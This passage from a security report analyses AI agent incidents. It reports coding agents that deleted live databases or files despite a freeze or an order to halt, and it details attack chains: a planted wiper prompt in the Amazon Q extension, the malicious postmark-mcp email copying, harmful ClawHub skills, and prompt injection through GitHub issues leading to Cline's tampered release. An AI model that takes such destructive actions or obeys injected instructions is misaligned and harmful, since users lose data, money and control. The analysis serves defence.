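The procurement scenario shows how excess access can build up without anyone deciding to take a large risk. An organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and it reviews those permissions only when the agent goes live. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output without checking it.

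An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and, through it, uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. No alarm goes off, because the logs show a trusted agent acting within its permissions. The agencies call this a confused deputy.

The organisation had rated the tool as low-risk, presumably because of what the tool itself did, but the rating left out what the tool could make the agent do. Giving the agent fewer permissions would have limited the loss even if the organisation had misjudged the tool. For example, the agent could have been allowed to prepare payments while the finance system required a separate approval to release them. Better logs would help investigators only if they recorded which request led to each payment as well as which agent made it.

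On access, the agencies' central advice is never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Their detailed recommendations include these:

- Limit each agent to the access its task requires, and withdraw any extra rights as soon as a subtask ends.
- Use credentials that expire when the job is done instead of long-lived keys.
- Check authorisation on every request while the agent runs, because a decision made at start-up may be out of date.
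- Give each agent its own identity, keep a register of approved agents and refuse access to any others.
- Prevent agents from changing their own permissions.

PocketOS's token would have failed the first two tests. Had it expired after the domain changes, the agent would have found a useless string.

The agencies also recommend some measures that don't limit access: explicit "do-not-do" rules, a clear order of priority among instructions in the prompt, and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. These may reduce mistakes, but Lemkin's orders were also do-not-do rules, and the agent broke them. The agencies list such measures beside hard limits on what a tool will accept, so a team using the guidance as a checklist should mark which items still work when the model ignores its instructions.

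### Should agents do only low-risk work?

The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would exclude an email assistant, which reads private correspondence, and an expense agent, which pays out money. It would also exclude most coding agents that work on a product with customers.

Organisations already use agents for more than low-risk tasks. The agencies open their guidance by noting that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in critical infrastructure and defence. They also give advice for high-stakes actions, such as requiring a person's approval in addition to agreement among several agents, which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. In their conclusion, the agencies relax the opening rule and advise organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and expand gradually. They also advise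 putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and evaluation methods mature.

There is a good argument for the strict rule. The agencies think that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. A company that can't estimate how often an agent will fail can still limit the damage from a failure, for example by using the agent only for low-risk tasks. The agencies also point out that a company may be able to simplify or drop a repetitive process instead of using an agent for it.

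The drawback is that many of the most useful tasks involve money, customers or private data. An organisation that has already given an agent such work is unlikely to stop because of one sentence, and it will find the detailed advice on permissions more useful.

The rule also classifies tasks, but a task can look harmless even when the agent's surroundings are dangerous. PocketOS's agent was doing routine work in a test environment, which many companies would have approved as low-risk. The agencies partly anticipate this by asking for mechanisms that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from taking on riskier work.

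The restriction therefore makes more sense as a limit on what an agent can reach. On that reading, a company could let an agent draft a sensitive supplier contract if the agent could not sign it, send it or otherwise pass on its contents, but should not let an agent tidy up files on a machine that holds the passwords to the company's live systems.

### Enforcement outside the model

Constantin reports that Steve Wilson, the founder of OWASP's list, recommends using read-only tools instead of general connectors, making requests under the user's own restricted identity, enforcing policy in software between the model and other systems, and requiring human approval for anything hard to reverse. Making actions reversible also helps, since the other controls will sometimes fail. The table applies all five controls to the two database deletions.

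| Control | Replit | PocketOS | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tools | The agent can only read during a freeze | The agent can manage only the staging environment | A general command tool may offer a way around them |
| The user's restricted identity | The session can change only development data | The token can change only domains | The user may have, or grant, too many rights |
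| A check on each call | The database refuses changes during a freeze | Railway refuses an unconfirmed deletion | Someone has to write the right rule |
| Reversible actions | The user restores the database | The user cancels the deletion within a set time | Nobody can call back leaked data |
| Human approval | Lemkin confirms the deletion | Crane confirms the deletion | People may approve without reading |

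Railway offers agents an MCP server with a fixed set of tools, but Abdelwahab goes too far in concluding that an agent using it can't go rogue. A fixed tool can still do harm within its function, and narrow tools restrict an agent only when it has no broader way to do the same thing. The PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's safer routes by sending a request directly with the token it had found.

Modes that remove tools need testing too. Crane quotes a member of Cursor's team who, in December 2025, acknowledged "a critical bug" in how the product enforced its planning mode. An agent had deleted files and shut down running programs after its user told it to halt.

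Railway's MCP server handles identity by having users sign in through a browser and choose which workspaces and projects the agent may use. It then issues a short-lived token, so no permanent token is stored in a file. The choice of projects matters as much as the sign-in. Lemkin was allowed to delete his own database, so an agent with all his permissions could have deleted it too.

### The Agent Control Standard

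The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is an open specification for the places in a program where a check on each call can run. Fogel (2026), whose company Pillar Security helped found the project, reports that the first public version, 0.1.0, appeared on 27 May 2026. OWASP announced in September that the project had joined its work on AI security.

An agent platform that follows the standard provides hooks, which are points where the program pauses and submits a proposed step to a policy. According to the Agent Control Standard's launch announcement, a hook fires when the agent receives input, calls a tool, moves from planning to execution, stores a memory, runs code or starts another agent. The policy answers "allow", "deny" or "modify" before the step takes effect. In a case like Replit's, the sequence might be as follows:

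1. The user switches on a freeze, and the program stores it as a setting.
2. The model requests a command that would delete records from the live database.
3. The hook pauses the command and passes it to the policy.
4. The policy reads the setting, finds that the command would change live data, and answers "deny".
5. The program discards the command and logs the refusal.

The freeze now holds even if the model never takes it into account, because the policy reads the setting directly.

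The standard also covers logs that trace what an agent did, and an inventory of its models, tools and other components that is updated as the agent changes. Fogel argues for a common standard because an agent's work may begin in a programmer's editor, pass through an MCP server and a build machine, and end in another company's application. The agent's identity may change at each step, and the controls don't carry over from one step to the next.

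OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* page describes policies that teams can move between agent frameworks, but this portability is still partly an ambition. At the launch, contributors were working out how companies should authenticate agents and issue them temporary credentials. According to a copy of the project's introduction, a sample application for enforcing policies is planned for after the first preview, and support for "deny" and "modify" in MCP is planned for a later version.

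A hook is also limited to what its policy can detect. At PocketOS, a hook on running code would have received a command addressed to Railway, and the policy would have needed a way to identify it as one that deleted a production database. Railway's system already had that information when the request arrived. A check there would have been simpler to write and would have covered agents without hooks. Crane likewise wants enforcement in the token system and in the code that carries out destructive requests, and calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing".

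The standard calls the component that applies the policy a "Guardian Agent". Engineers can test what this component will refuse if it follows fixed rules, but if it is another language model, its decisions are also unpredictable.

Microsoft has published a separate Agent Control Specification with the same abbreviation, so a contract or design document should give the full name. OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, published on 10 November 2026, guides developers and defenders on architecture, identity and access, protection while an agent runs, supply chains and testing. A team would need these measures even with perfect hooks, since a policy that denies deletions doesn't stop an agent from reading too much.

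### Actions that someone can undo

Before the PocketOS deletion, Railway gave customers who deleted a database through its website 48 hours to change their minds. It deleted the database immediately if the request came through its programming interface, which the agent used. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

Abdelwahab explains that the agent's deletion request also made newer backups appear unavailable. Crane believed they were gone and restored a three-month-old copy. Railway now delays deleting backups too. A company should keep at least one copy that the agent's credentials can't access, and should practise restoring it.

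Even successful recovery takes time. On the Saturday after the deletion, customers arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. A 48-hour delay would have shortened that disruption only if someone had noticed the deletion and cancelled it quickly.

Some actions can't be reliably undone. A company can't make a client file confidential again once an outsider has read it, and it may not recover money after a thief has moved it on. Such actions need to be blocked or approved before they happen.

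### When approvals become routine

The usual objection to human approval is that people who see too many requests stop reading them. Anthropic's test of its coding agent supports this, since testers caught fewer dangerous commands after seeing many approval prompts. Requiring approval for every action may interrupt people often but add little protection.

The six agencies would require approval only for actions where an error would do serious harm, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. They also say that designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decided this could exempt its own actions.

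Suppose a coding agent takes 300 actions in a day and two of them would delete live data. If the user has to approve all 300 at ten seconds each, that takes 50 minutes, and they may approve the two deletions out of habit. If only the deletions need approval, the user can spend five minutes on each and still save 40 minutes. The other 298 actions then need limits that work without a person, such as a test database and a login that can't change live data.

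Asking for permission less often probably helps, but Anthropic's figures don't measure how well people judge a request that appears twice a day. The benefit also depends on what the person sees. A line of code is easy to approve without thinking, whereas "This will delete 1,206 executive records from the live database" is harder to misunderstand. Ordinary software should generate that sentence from the command and the database, because if the agent writes it, the user is relying on the same source that gave Lemkin false information about his backups.

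The agent must also be unable to give the approval itself. Crane suggests asking the user to confirm by text message or email, or to type the name of the item to be deleted. Typing a name is weak protection if the agent controls the keyboard, as is a message if the agent can read the inbox. Confirming on a separate device is safer. If nobody answers, the program should not take the action.

A tired user may still approve the wrong deletion, so the company should also keep the 48-hour delay. A delay after client files are released is useless, so the company could require a second person's approval for a release or block it.

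## Supply-chain compromise: the Amazon Q extension and the postmark-mcp server

Limiting an agent's permissions helps less when the tool that holds the permissions is harmful. In July 2025, an intruder got code into an official release of the Amazon Q extension, a coding assistant. Two months later, postmark-mcp, a tool that lets AI assistants send email, began copying users' messages to a stranger. In both cases, people received the harmful version by installing or updating software in the usual way.

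### What an agent takes from others

Most of an agent usually comes from outside the company that uses it. The email assistant might include all of these parts:

| Component | What it contributes | When it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The learned numbers that produce the output | A downloaded file stays the same, but a provider can update a hosted model at any time |
| Packages | Ordinary code that the program relies on | At each build, or during a task if the agent installs packages itself |
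| Extensions | A connection to an editor, browser or mail program | Whenever the extension updates, often automatically |
| MCP servers | Tools and data | At each update if the server runs locally, at any time if it runs elsewhere |
| Tool descriptions | Text that tells the model what each tool does | Whenever the server sends a new description |
| Skills | Instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts | At each update, or at each use if the instructions refer to a web page |
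| Retrieved data | Messages, documents and search results | At every search |

A team can inspect model files and packages before launch and keep those exact copies, but code on a server that someone else runs can change after the team approves it. Cycode, which sells application security, notes in its guide to the OWASP agentic list that agents can also find and connect new components while they run. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies list this among the risks of third-party components, along with malicious tools whose names resemble legitimate ones.

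### How the change got into Amazon's release

Amazon Q Developer is an AI assistant that writes code and runs commands. Programmers can use it through an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. The extension is open source, so anyone can propose a change, and an Amazon service called CodeBuild automatically built and tested the proposed changes.

To do this, CodeBuild held an access token for the code repository. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division, explains in a bulletin about CodeBuild that an intruder extracted the token through the automated build process. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) describes the token as "inappropriately scoped", because it allowed its holder to add code to the repository. The intruder added code, which the release process automatically included in version 1.84.0.

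Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* pieces together the dates from public logs. Times are in UTC.

| Date in July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 | The intruder adds a set of instructions for the assistant and, separately, code that will bring them into the release |
| 17, 20:29 | Amazon releases version 1.84.0 |
| 18, 23:21 | Developers remove the code from the repository |
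| 19, 03:58 | Amazon releases a clean version, 1.85.0 |
| 23 | 404 Media reports the break-in |

The instructions told the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The added code would have started the assistant with its confirmation prompts switched off, so the user would have had no chance to refuse.

According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times. That total covers every installation since the extension joined Microsoft's marketplace. Version 1.84.0 was the latest release for only about 31 hours, and neither AWS bulletin gives the number of people who received it.

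### Why nobody reported any damage

According to the vulnerability record that Tenable reproduces, the planted code ran when a user opened the extension, but a syntax error prevented it from calling the assistant. AWS told SC Media that the incident had affected no customer resources. The intruder claimed to have broken the code on purpose, as a warning about Amazon's security. In *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, 404 Media judged the actual risk to be low.

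Corey Quinn, a commentator on AWS, disputes that Amazon could know this. As The Stack reports, Quinn points out that the instructions told the assistant to record its deletions only on the user's machine, where Amazon couldn't see them. The objection is fair if the company relied on the absence of complaints, but the syntax error is better evidence because every copy of the release contained it and anyone can examine the code.

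That evidence covers only the code that investigators found. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity published the timeline, asked AWS what else the token could reach, which AWS repositories had been vulnerable and for how long. The intruder claimed to have received administrator access after submitting a simple proposal in June, but Zenity Labs found no June activity by the intruder's account in the public logs. It is reasonable to conclude that the planted instructions harmed nobody, but less certain that the intruder did nothing else.

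AWS found that the intruder had also obtained the token for another of its repositories. In *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (January 2026), AWS disclosed that researchers had found a related mistake in the settings of four more repositories.

AWS published its bulletin on the evening of 23 July, hours after the press report and four days after the clean release. The intruder reportedly wanted to see whether Amazon would own up, and McLaughlin concluded in The Information that it had failed that test. The delay also mattered because some users still had version 1.84.0 installed and had no reason to remove it until someone told them.

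### A copied email server

Companies use Postmark to send emails such as receipts and password resets. Its developers had put an MCP server on GitHub so that AI assistants could send email through Postmark. Another developer copied the code and published it under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Postmark says it had no involvement with the package and had not published its own server on npm.

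The first 15 versions of postmark-mcp worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code, which sent a blind copy of every email to an address outside the user's company. The security firm Koi noticed the change and disclosed it on 25 September 2025. The developer did not answer Koi's questions but deleted the package. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, also dates the malicious behaviour to version 1.0.16.

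The figures that circulated afterwards vary in reliability.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,643 downloads in total | The count that The Hacker News (2025) reported | How often someone or something downloaded any version |
| 1,500 downloads a week | Koi's disclosure | Roughly the same thing, since the package existed for about ten days |
| 300 organisations | Koi's guess that 20 per cent of 1,500 downloads were in active use | Nothing about actual victims |
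| 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day | Koi's guess of 10 to 50 emails from each organisation | Nothing about actual losses |

The number of downloads may exceed the number of organisations using a package, because one developer may install it several times and automated systems download packages too. Koi called its numbers a "guesstimate", and none of the disclosures names a confirmed victim. Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* says the real scope is unknown and may have been smaller, but omits the words "a day" from Koi's estimate.

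The postmark-mcp package had a clean record for only about two days. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) reports that the first version appeared on 15 September and the malicious one by 17 September. These dates don't support Koi's description of a tool that earned its users' trust over months. The package's fifteen version numbers could suggest a longer history to someone who didn't check the dates.

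The assistant had no way to detect the theft. If the employee's email assistant had used this server to write to a client, the model would have requested a message to one recipient, and the server would then have added the second recipient and reported success. A hook or a CaMeL policy placed before the tool call would also have approved the message, because the request it checked was harmless.

### What an inspection has to cover

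Part of the harmful material in the Amazon Q extension was plain-English instructions to an assistant, which a conventional scanner may miss because it looks for dangerous patterns in code. The build process fetched these instructions only when it produced the public release, so a test build would not have contained them. To find them, an inspector had to read the finished release, including its text, and consider what an assistant would do with that text.

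Skills raise the same problem on a larger scale. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) calls a skill's main text file "operational text" because it influences both when an agent chooses the skill and what the agent then does. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined 157 malicious skills and found 632 vulnerabilities, 532 of them (84.2 per cent) in these text files. That share may partly reflect where researchers have looked, since *MalSkillBench* (2026) notes that studies of skills have concentrated on instructions and paid less attention to the accompanying scripts.

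The postmark-mcp line was ordinary code that a scanner could read, but it was hard to recognise as harmful. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) observes that the change involved no disguised code and no conventional malware. Many legitimate programs send blind copies, so a scanner can't reject every package that does. Koi's software flagged the package because its behaviour had changed between versions. A company that had reviewed version 1.0.15 thoroughly and then accepted updates automatically would have installed version 1.0.16 without checking it.

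### Tool misuse or supply chain?

In its December 2025 announcement, OWASP lists the Amazon Q incident under tool misuse rather than supply-chain vulnerabilities. Cycode's guide uses the same classification but describes the incident as equally a supply-chain story.

The tool-misuse label draws attention to what the assistant could have done with its legitimate tools. A team that classifies the case this way will probably restrict deletion commands and require confirmation, but it may not check who can add code to its own releases, which is where Amazon's defences failed. The supply-chain compromise succeeded, while the tool misuse never happened because the call to the assistant failed.

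Matt Moore of the security company Chainguard takes the opposite view from OWASP and told The Stack, "AI wasn't the problem. It was the bait." Moore is right about how the attacker got in, since someone with the same token could have shipped ordinary malware in a product without AI. But a team that treated the case only as a leaked credential would fix the token and leave the assistant able to delete cloud resources whenever it read instructions to do so.

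Prompt injection also fits, because the planted instructions were meant to turn the assistant against its user. At Amazon, a tampered release carried the injection. The order was reversed in February 2026 at Cline, another coding agent, where an injection led to a tampered release. Analysts could record all of this with separate labels of the kind that Baek and colleagues use.

### ClawHub after it added screening

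Skills have been the main supply-chain problem of 2026. OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own machines, and ClawHub is its marketplace for skills. In February, Koi audited 2,857 ClawHub skills and found 341 malicious ones (The Hacker News, 2026). Of these, 335 belonged to a single campaign that used fake installation requirements to put password-stealing software on Macs.

That makes about 12 per cent of the skills in the audit, but the rate doesn't apply to skills in general. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports that researchers ran suspicious skills in an isolated environment and confirmed 157 malicious ones among 98,380 registry entries, or about 0.16 per cent. Rates can differ this much because one busy campaign can dominate a small marketplace and because researchers require different amounts of proof.

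ClawHub responded to the February findings by scanning skills with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, and with a scanner called ClawScan. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, then studied the marketplace until May and found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. Two delivered password-stealing software much as the February campaign had, and one of them had passed ClawHub's audit. Another was in a file so large that many scanners would skip it.

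The remaining two skills contained no conventional malware. One pooled its users' cryptocurrency in a scheme to push up the price of a token. The other offered advice on banks and brokers, but whenever someone used it, the agent fetched a list of products from the publisher's website and recommended them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations without editing the skill that ClawHub had scanned.

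After Unit 42 reported the five skills, ClawHub deleted them all and banned the accounts. In June it announced that NVIDIA would help screen submissions. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so its findings show that screening can fail but not how often. Palo Alto Networks also sells protection against such skills, including Koi's product.

*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes how the security firm AIR published a harmless test skill in June 2026 and changed the content it linked to after the skill had passed review. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports AIR's claim that the skill reached 26,000 agents. TechRadar's 2026 article *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers have also copied legitimate skills and added malicious code later, much as the publisher of postmark-mcp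 did. One family of such skills reached 1.7 million downloads, though this figure again doesn't measure the number of victims.

### Five defences

No single defence would have dealt with all three cases. The table shows what each defence could have done if the company had used it properly.

| Defence | Amazon Q | postmark-mcp | ClawHub's financial adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions | Keeps existing users on the previous release | Keeps existing users on a clean version | Fixes the skill but not the list it fetches |
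| Signed provenance | Confirms that the release came from Amazon | Can reveal that Postmark did not publish the package | Confirms who published the skill |
| AI bill of materials | Shows who has version 1.84.0 | Shows who has the package | Shows who has the skill |
| Vetted registry | Has little reason to suspect a genuine publisher | May reject a copy that uses another company's name | Missed it |
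| Isolation | Limits which files and cloud resources the assistant can delete | Doesn't stop a mail tool from sending mail | Can block the publisher's website |

*Pinning* means recording the exact version of a component so that it changes only when someone chooses to update it. This gives the team time to compare a new version with the old one. But a person who first installed postmark-mcp on 18 September could have pinned a malicious version, and a user who pinned Amazon Q at 1.84.0 would have missed the fix.

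A company that waited two weeks before accepting new versions would have avoided both compromises, because Amazon replaced its release in less than two days and Koi exposed postmark-mcp eight days after the malicious update. The policy would need an exception for urgent security fixes, and it works only if somebody else examines the new version during the wait.

The software must also enforce the pin. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw that AIR disclosed in September. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the pinned version of a plugin but didn't verify that the code they received matched it. A team could therefore have pinned a plugin correctly and still run different code.

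*Signed provenance* is a verifiable record of who built a package and from what source. If the official Postmark server had carried such a record, a careful user could have seen that the npm copy lacked it. But Semgrep points out that stronger publisher verification doesn't help people who install an unofficial copy without checking it. An accurate record would not have helped at Amazon either, because the company's own release process built the harmful version. Moore would have started the checks earlier, with signatures on each code change, rules that keep unreviewed changes out of the main branch, and short-lived credentials.

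Systems that establish provenance can also have flaws. npm's Trusted Publishing lets an approved build process release a package without a long-lived token, which removes the kind of credential the intruder took from Amazon. In October 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reported a weakness in Trusted Publishing that had exposed more than 1,500 packages with a combined ten million downloads.

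An *AI bill of materials* is an inventory of the models, data and tools in a system. Cycode recommends that it cover every agent, framework and MCP server, and says that auditors are beginning to expect one. The inventory can't show that a component is safe, but it helps a company find where it uses a component that is later discovered to be unsafe. Snyk warns that copies of postmark-mcp kept running after the package disappeared from npm, so each company had to find its own copies. Koi says that MCP servers are often missing from inventories because developers install them without telling the security team.

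The inventory also has to keep up with what the agent loads. For the financial adviser, an entry with only the skill's name and version would have been correct but incomplete, because the product list determined what the agent recommended. A better entry would also list the websites the skill contacts, so that the company could review any new one.

Vetted registries reduce the number of harmful components but don't eliminate them. *MalSkills* (2026) tested a detection tool on skills from seven registries. The tool flagged 620 skills, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 400 were malicious, including 262 from the three registries that claimed to have security checks. The other 220 were false alarms, so a registry that blocked every flagged skill would have turned away many honest publishers. A registry can close some gaps without better detection, for example by refusing any file that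 its scanner can't read in full.

*Isolation* limits the damage a harmful component can do if it gets through anyway. Unit 42 found that a skill on OpenClaw runs with all of the agent's authority, so installing one gives it access to the agent's accounts. A company can instead run each tool separately, with its own credentials and a short list of permitted connections. A coding assistant, for example, might have access only to one project folder and a cloud test account, so the planted instructions could have deleted little even if they had worked.

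An email tool is harder to isolate because it needs to send messages, and postmark-mcp's stolen copies left through Postmark's own service with the legitimate mail. The company could still have a separate program compare the recipients the assistant requested with those in the mail service's log. That check would have revealed the extra address on the first message.

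## The Cline release of February 2026: three exposures in one incident

On 17 February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent, on npm. The project had been using a second AI agent to sort public bug reports, and this gave anyone who filed a report a path to the credentials for publishing releases. That path involved prompt injection, excessive agency and supply-chain compromise, though nobody has publicly proved that the intruder followed all of it.

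### Eight hours on npm

The unauthorised release was version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, it appeared at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, and Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23. Cline deprecated 2.3.0 seven minutes later, according to the official advisory, which OSV reproduces. Cline's extensions for code editors were unaffected.

Version 2.3.0 contained the same program as the previous release, plus one instruction that installed OpenClaw, the assistant whose skills marketplace also had problems that month. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads of all versions over 30 days, or about 4,650 in an average eight hours, so 4,000 is close to normal traffic. As with postmark-mcp, the download count doesn't show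 how many people the release affected. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

Cline says OpenClaw poses no security risk. Likhith considers it dangerous to install secretly because it can run commands, read passwords and keep a service running in the background. Plate rates the impact as low because the release never started that service. Plate's view fits what this release did, but the harm was limited because of what the intruder chose to install. The same credential could have published password-stealing software.

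### From a bug report to a release

The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and published it on 9 February as adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*. On 21 December 2025, Cline had set up an agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, to answer new issues. An issue is a public report or request on GitHub, and anyone with an account can open one. In general terms, the path had five steps:

1. An outsider opens an issue, and the program copies its title into the model's prompt. **Prompt injection** enters here.
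2. The agent obeys the title and runs code that the outsider chose. **Excessive agency** enters here, because sorting reports doesn't require running commands or editing files.
3. That code changes files in a cache, a shared store that lets automated jobs reuse earlier work. **Supply-chain compromise** begins here, because the job that builds Cline's nightly test version takes files from the same cache.
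4. The nightly job runs the altered files, which can then read its publishing credentials.
5. Someone uses a stolen credential to publish a new version. The supply-chain compromise now reaches Cline's users.

Two of OWASP's three causes of excessive agency are easy to see. The agent had tools it didn't need, and it ran for any stranger without a maintainer's approval. The third, excessive permissions, was harder to spot because Cline had limited the agent's GitHub access to reading code and writing on issues, but every job in the same part of the repository could also use the cache. Cline now describes the arrangement as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands.

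### What the evidence establishes

Khan tested the first steps on a copy of Cline's repository, where the agent ran his code every time. He worked out the remaining steps from Cline's settings and did not try them on the real release system.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An issue could make the agent run an outsider's code | Khan's tests, and Cline's agreement | Established |
| That code could reach the publishing credentials | Khan's analysis, and Cline's agreement | Accepted by both sides |
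| Someone tried this before Khan's article | A deleted issue from 28 January, recovered from an archive | Well supported |
| Someone tampered with the cache | Unusual failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February | Likely |
| The intruder used an exposed npm token for version 2.3.0 | Cline's investigation | Established |
| Whoever opened the January issue also published version 2.3.0 | Timing and method | Unproven |

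Michael Bargury of Zenity recovered the January issue. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) attributes the release with high confidence to the account that opened the issue. That account had just probed a repository in which another company invited people to look for flaws, so Bargury thinks the account's owner was a bug hunter giving a demonstration. The harmless choice of software would fit that explanation. But the account and the code it used have disappeared, and Bargury shows no direct link between them and the npm token.

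The Hacker News writes that the published attack chain is "exactly what happened", but adds that nobody knows who was responsible. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief took the token, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that someone "reportedly" exploited the agent. The cautious wording is more accurate, though the published attack chain explains the theft well and none of these accounts proposes another.

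### The delay over disclosure

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January through GitHub's private channel and by email. He wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January, messaged the chief executive on 18 January and emailed the company again on 7 February. He received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, 39 days after the first report, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

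Cline doesn't dispute the delay and told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable". In its defence, it said that requiring a maintainer's approval for production releases had reduced the exposure. But Khan had already pointed out that the nightly job's credentials could also publish production versions. The events of 17 February support him, since the intruder published directly with a token, without approval.

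Khan's testing may have prompted the January attempt, but his article did not, because it was published 12 days later. Bargury found that the January issue copied wording from Khan's test repository, which had been public. A private repository would have made the flaw harder to find, but Cline also had almost four weeks to fix it before the first known attempt to exploit it.

Cline made a second mistake on 9 February, when it deleted the wrong npm token while replacing its credentials and left the exposed one working. It checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one. The next day, someone emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to hold working credentials, and he forwarded the warning. Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked every old token and that users didn't need to do anything. Six days later, the intruder used the token. When it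 replaces a credential, Cline now tests the old one to confirm that it no longer works.

### The boundaries Cline had and the ones it needed

| Boundary | What Cline had | What it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Public issues and the agent | Nothing: anyone could start the agent and put text in its prompt | A limit on who could start it, or an agent without dangerous tools |
| The agent and the source code | Read-only access | Nothing more |
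| The agent's job and the release job | Nothing: both used one cache | No shared files that the agent's job could change |
| Nightly and production releases | Separate jobs, but credentials with the same power | Credentials that could publish only nightly versions |
| Cline and npm | Verified publishing from an approved build, plus a token that bypassed it | Verified publishing only |

Cline checked every change to its main code from the period and found no unauthorised ones. But the intruder didn't need to change the source code, because npm accepted a finished package from anyone with the token.

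Before the incident, GitHub had advised developers to isolate jobs that handle untrusted material from privileged jobs. Its default settings made that difficult, because a job could write to the cache even if its developer had never set up caching.

### Which controls would have broken the chain

A control breaks the chain if it works whatever the model does and however often the attacker tries.

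| Link | Would have broken it | Would only have reduced the odds |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider starts the agent | Only people who can already change the code may start it | The prompt tells the model to ignore instructions in issues |
| The agent runs the outsider's code | The agent has no tools for running commands or editing files | A model that resists injection better |
| Altered files reach the release job | The release job doesn't use the cache, or the agent's job can only read it | Cline clears the cache regularly |
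| The nightly job exposes production credentials | Nightly versions have their own package and credentials | Cline replaces its credentials regularly |
| The intruder publishes with the token | npm accepts releases only from the approved build | Software raises an alarm about unusual releases |
| Users install the release | The installer refuses versions without a verified origin | Users wait two days before updating |

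Restricting who could start the agent would have stopped outsiders but defeated much of the agent's purpose, since outsiders write many of the bug reports. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, still recommend such restrictions. They found that many vulnerable projects relied on a warning in the prompt, which, like Lemkin's freeze, does not control access.

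Removing the agent's tools would have limited the harm to Cline. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks through proposed code changes on live GitHub repositories. All nine succeeded against undefended agents. Five still worked after the researchers restricted the agents' tools, but none of these stole credentials. Four distorted the agent's review of the code and one ran up its costs. Without tools, a misled agent at Cline might have posted a foolish reply, but it couldn't have altered the cache.

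A more resistant model would have been a weaker defence. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all four attacks hidden in the text of issues and proposed changes. Khan's wording still worked every time on Claude Opus 4.5. Isbarov and colleagues ran each attack five times and calculate that an attack that failed all five times could have a true success rate of up to 43 per cent. The January account also kept trying, opening several more issues over the next three days.

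Khan recommended keeping the cache out of any job that holds publishing credentials, even though builds would take a few minutes longer. Cline has done so. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced a broader fix in June. Jobs that outsiders can trigger may now read the main cache but not write to it, which protects projects whose developers never knew about the problem.

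Plate's recommendation concerns the last step before publication. Cline already used npm's verified publishing but apparently hadn't switched off publishing with ordinary tokens. Switching that off would have made the stolen token useless on 17 February. But an approved build can also produce a harmful release, as the Amazon Q case showed, so Cline needed to protect the build as well as the token.

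Version 2.3.0 lacked the record of origin that npm attaches to verified releases, which was a warning sign for users. StepSecurity, the security company for which Likhith writes, noticed this and flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared, but downloads continued for almost eight hours. Plate doubts that people can check such records by hand, since most packages are installed as dependencies of other packages, and wants installers to check them instead. StepSecurity sells a tool that enforces a two-day wait before new releases can be installed, which would have been long enough here.

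### Why three separate reviews could pass

Suppose Cline had asked three people to review the system in January, one each for the agent, the build system and the package. The first would have seen that the agent couldn't change the source code and that the only credential it could reach directly was the key for the AI service. The second would have seen that only the release jobs held publishing credentials and that caching was normal practice. The third, if version 2.3.0 had existed by then, would have seen the official account, an unchanged program and a legitimate piece of extra software.

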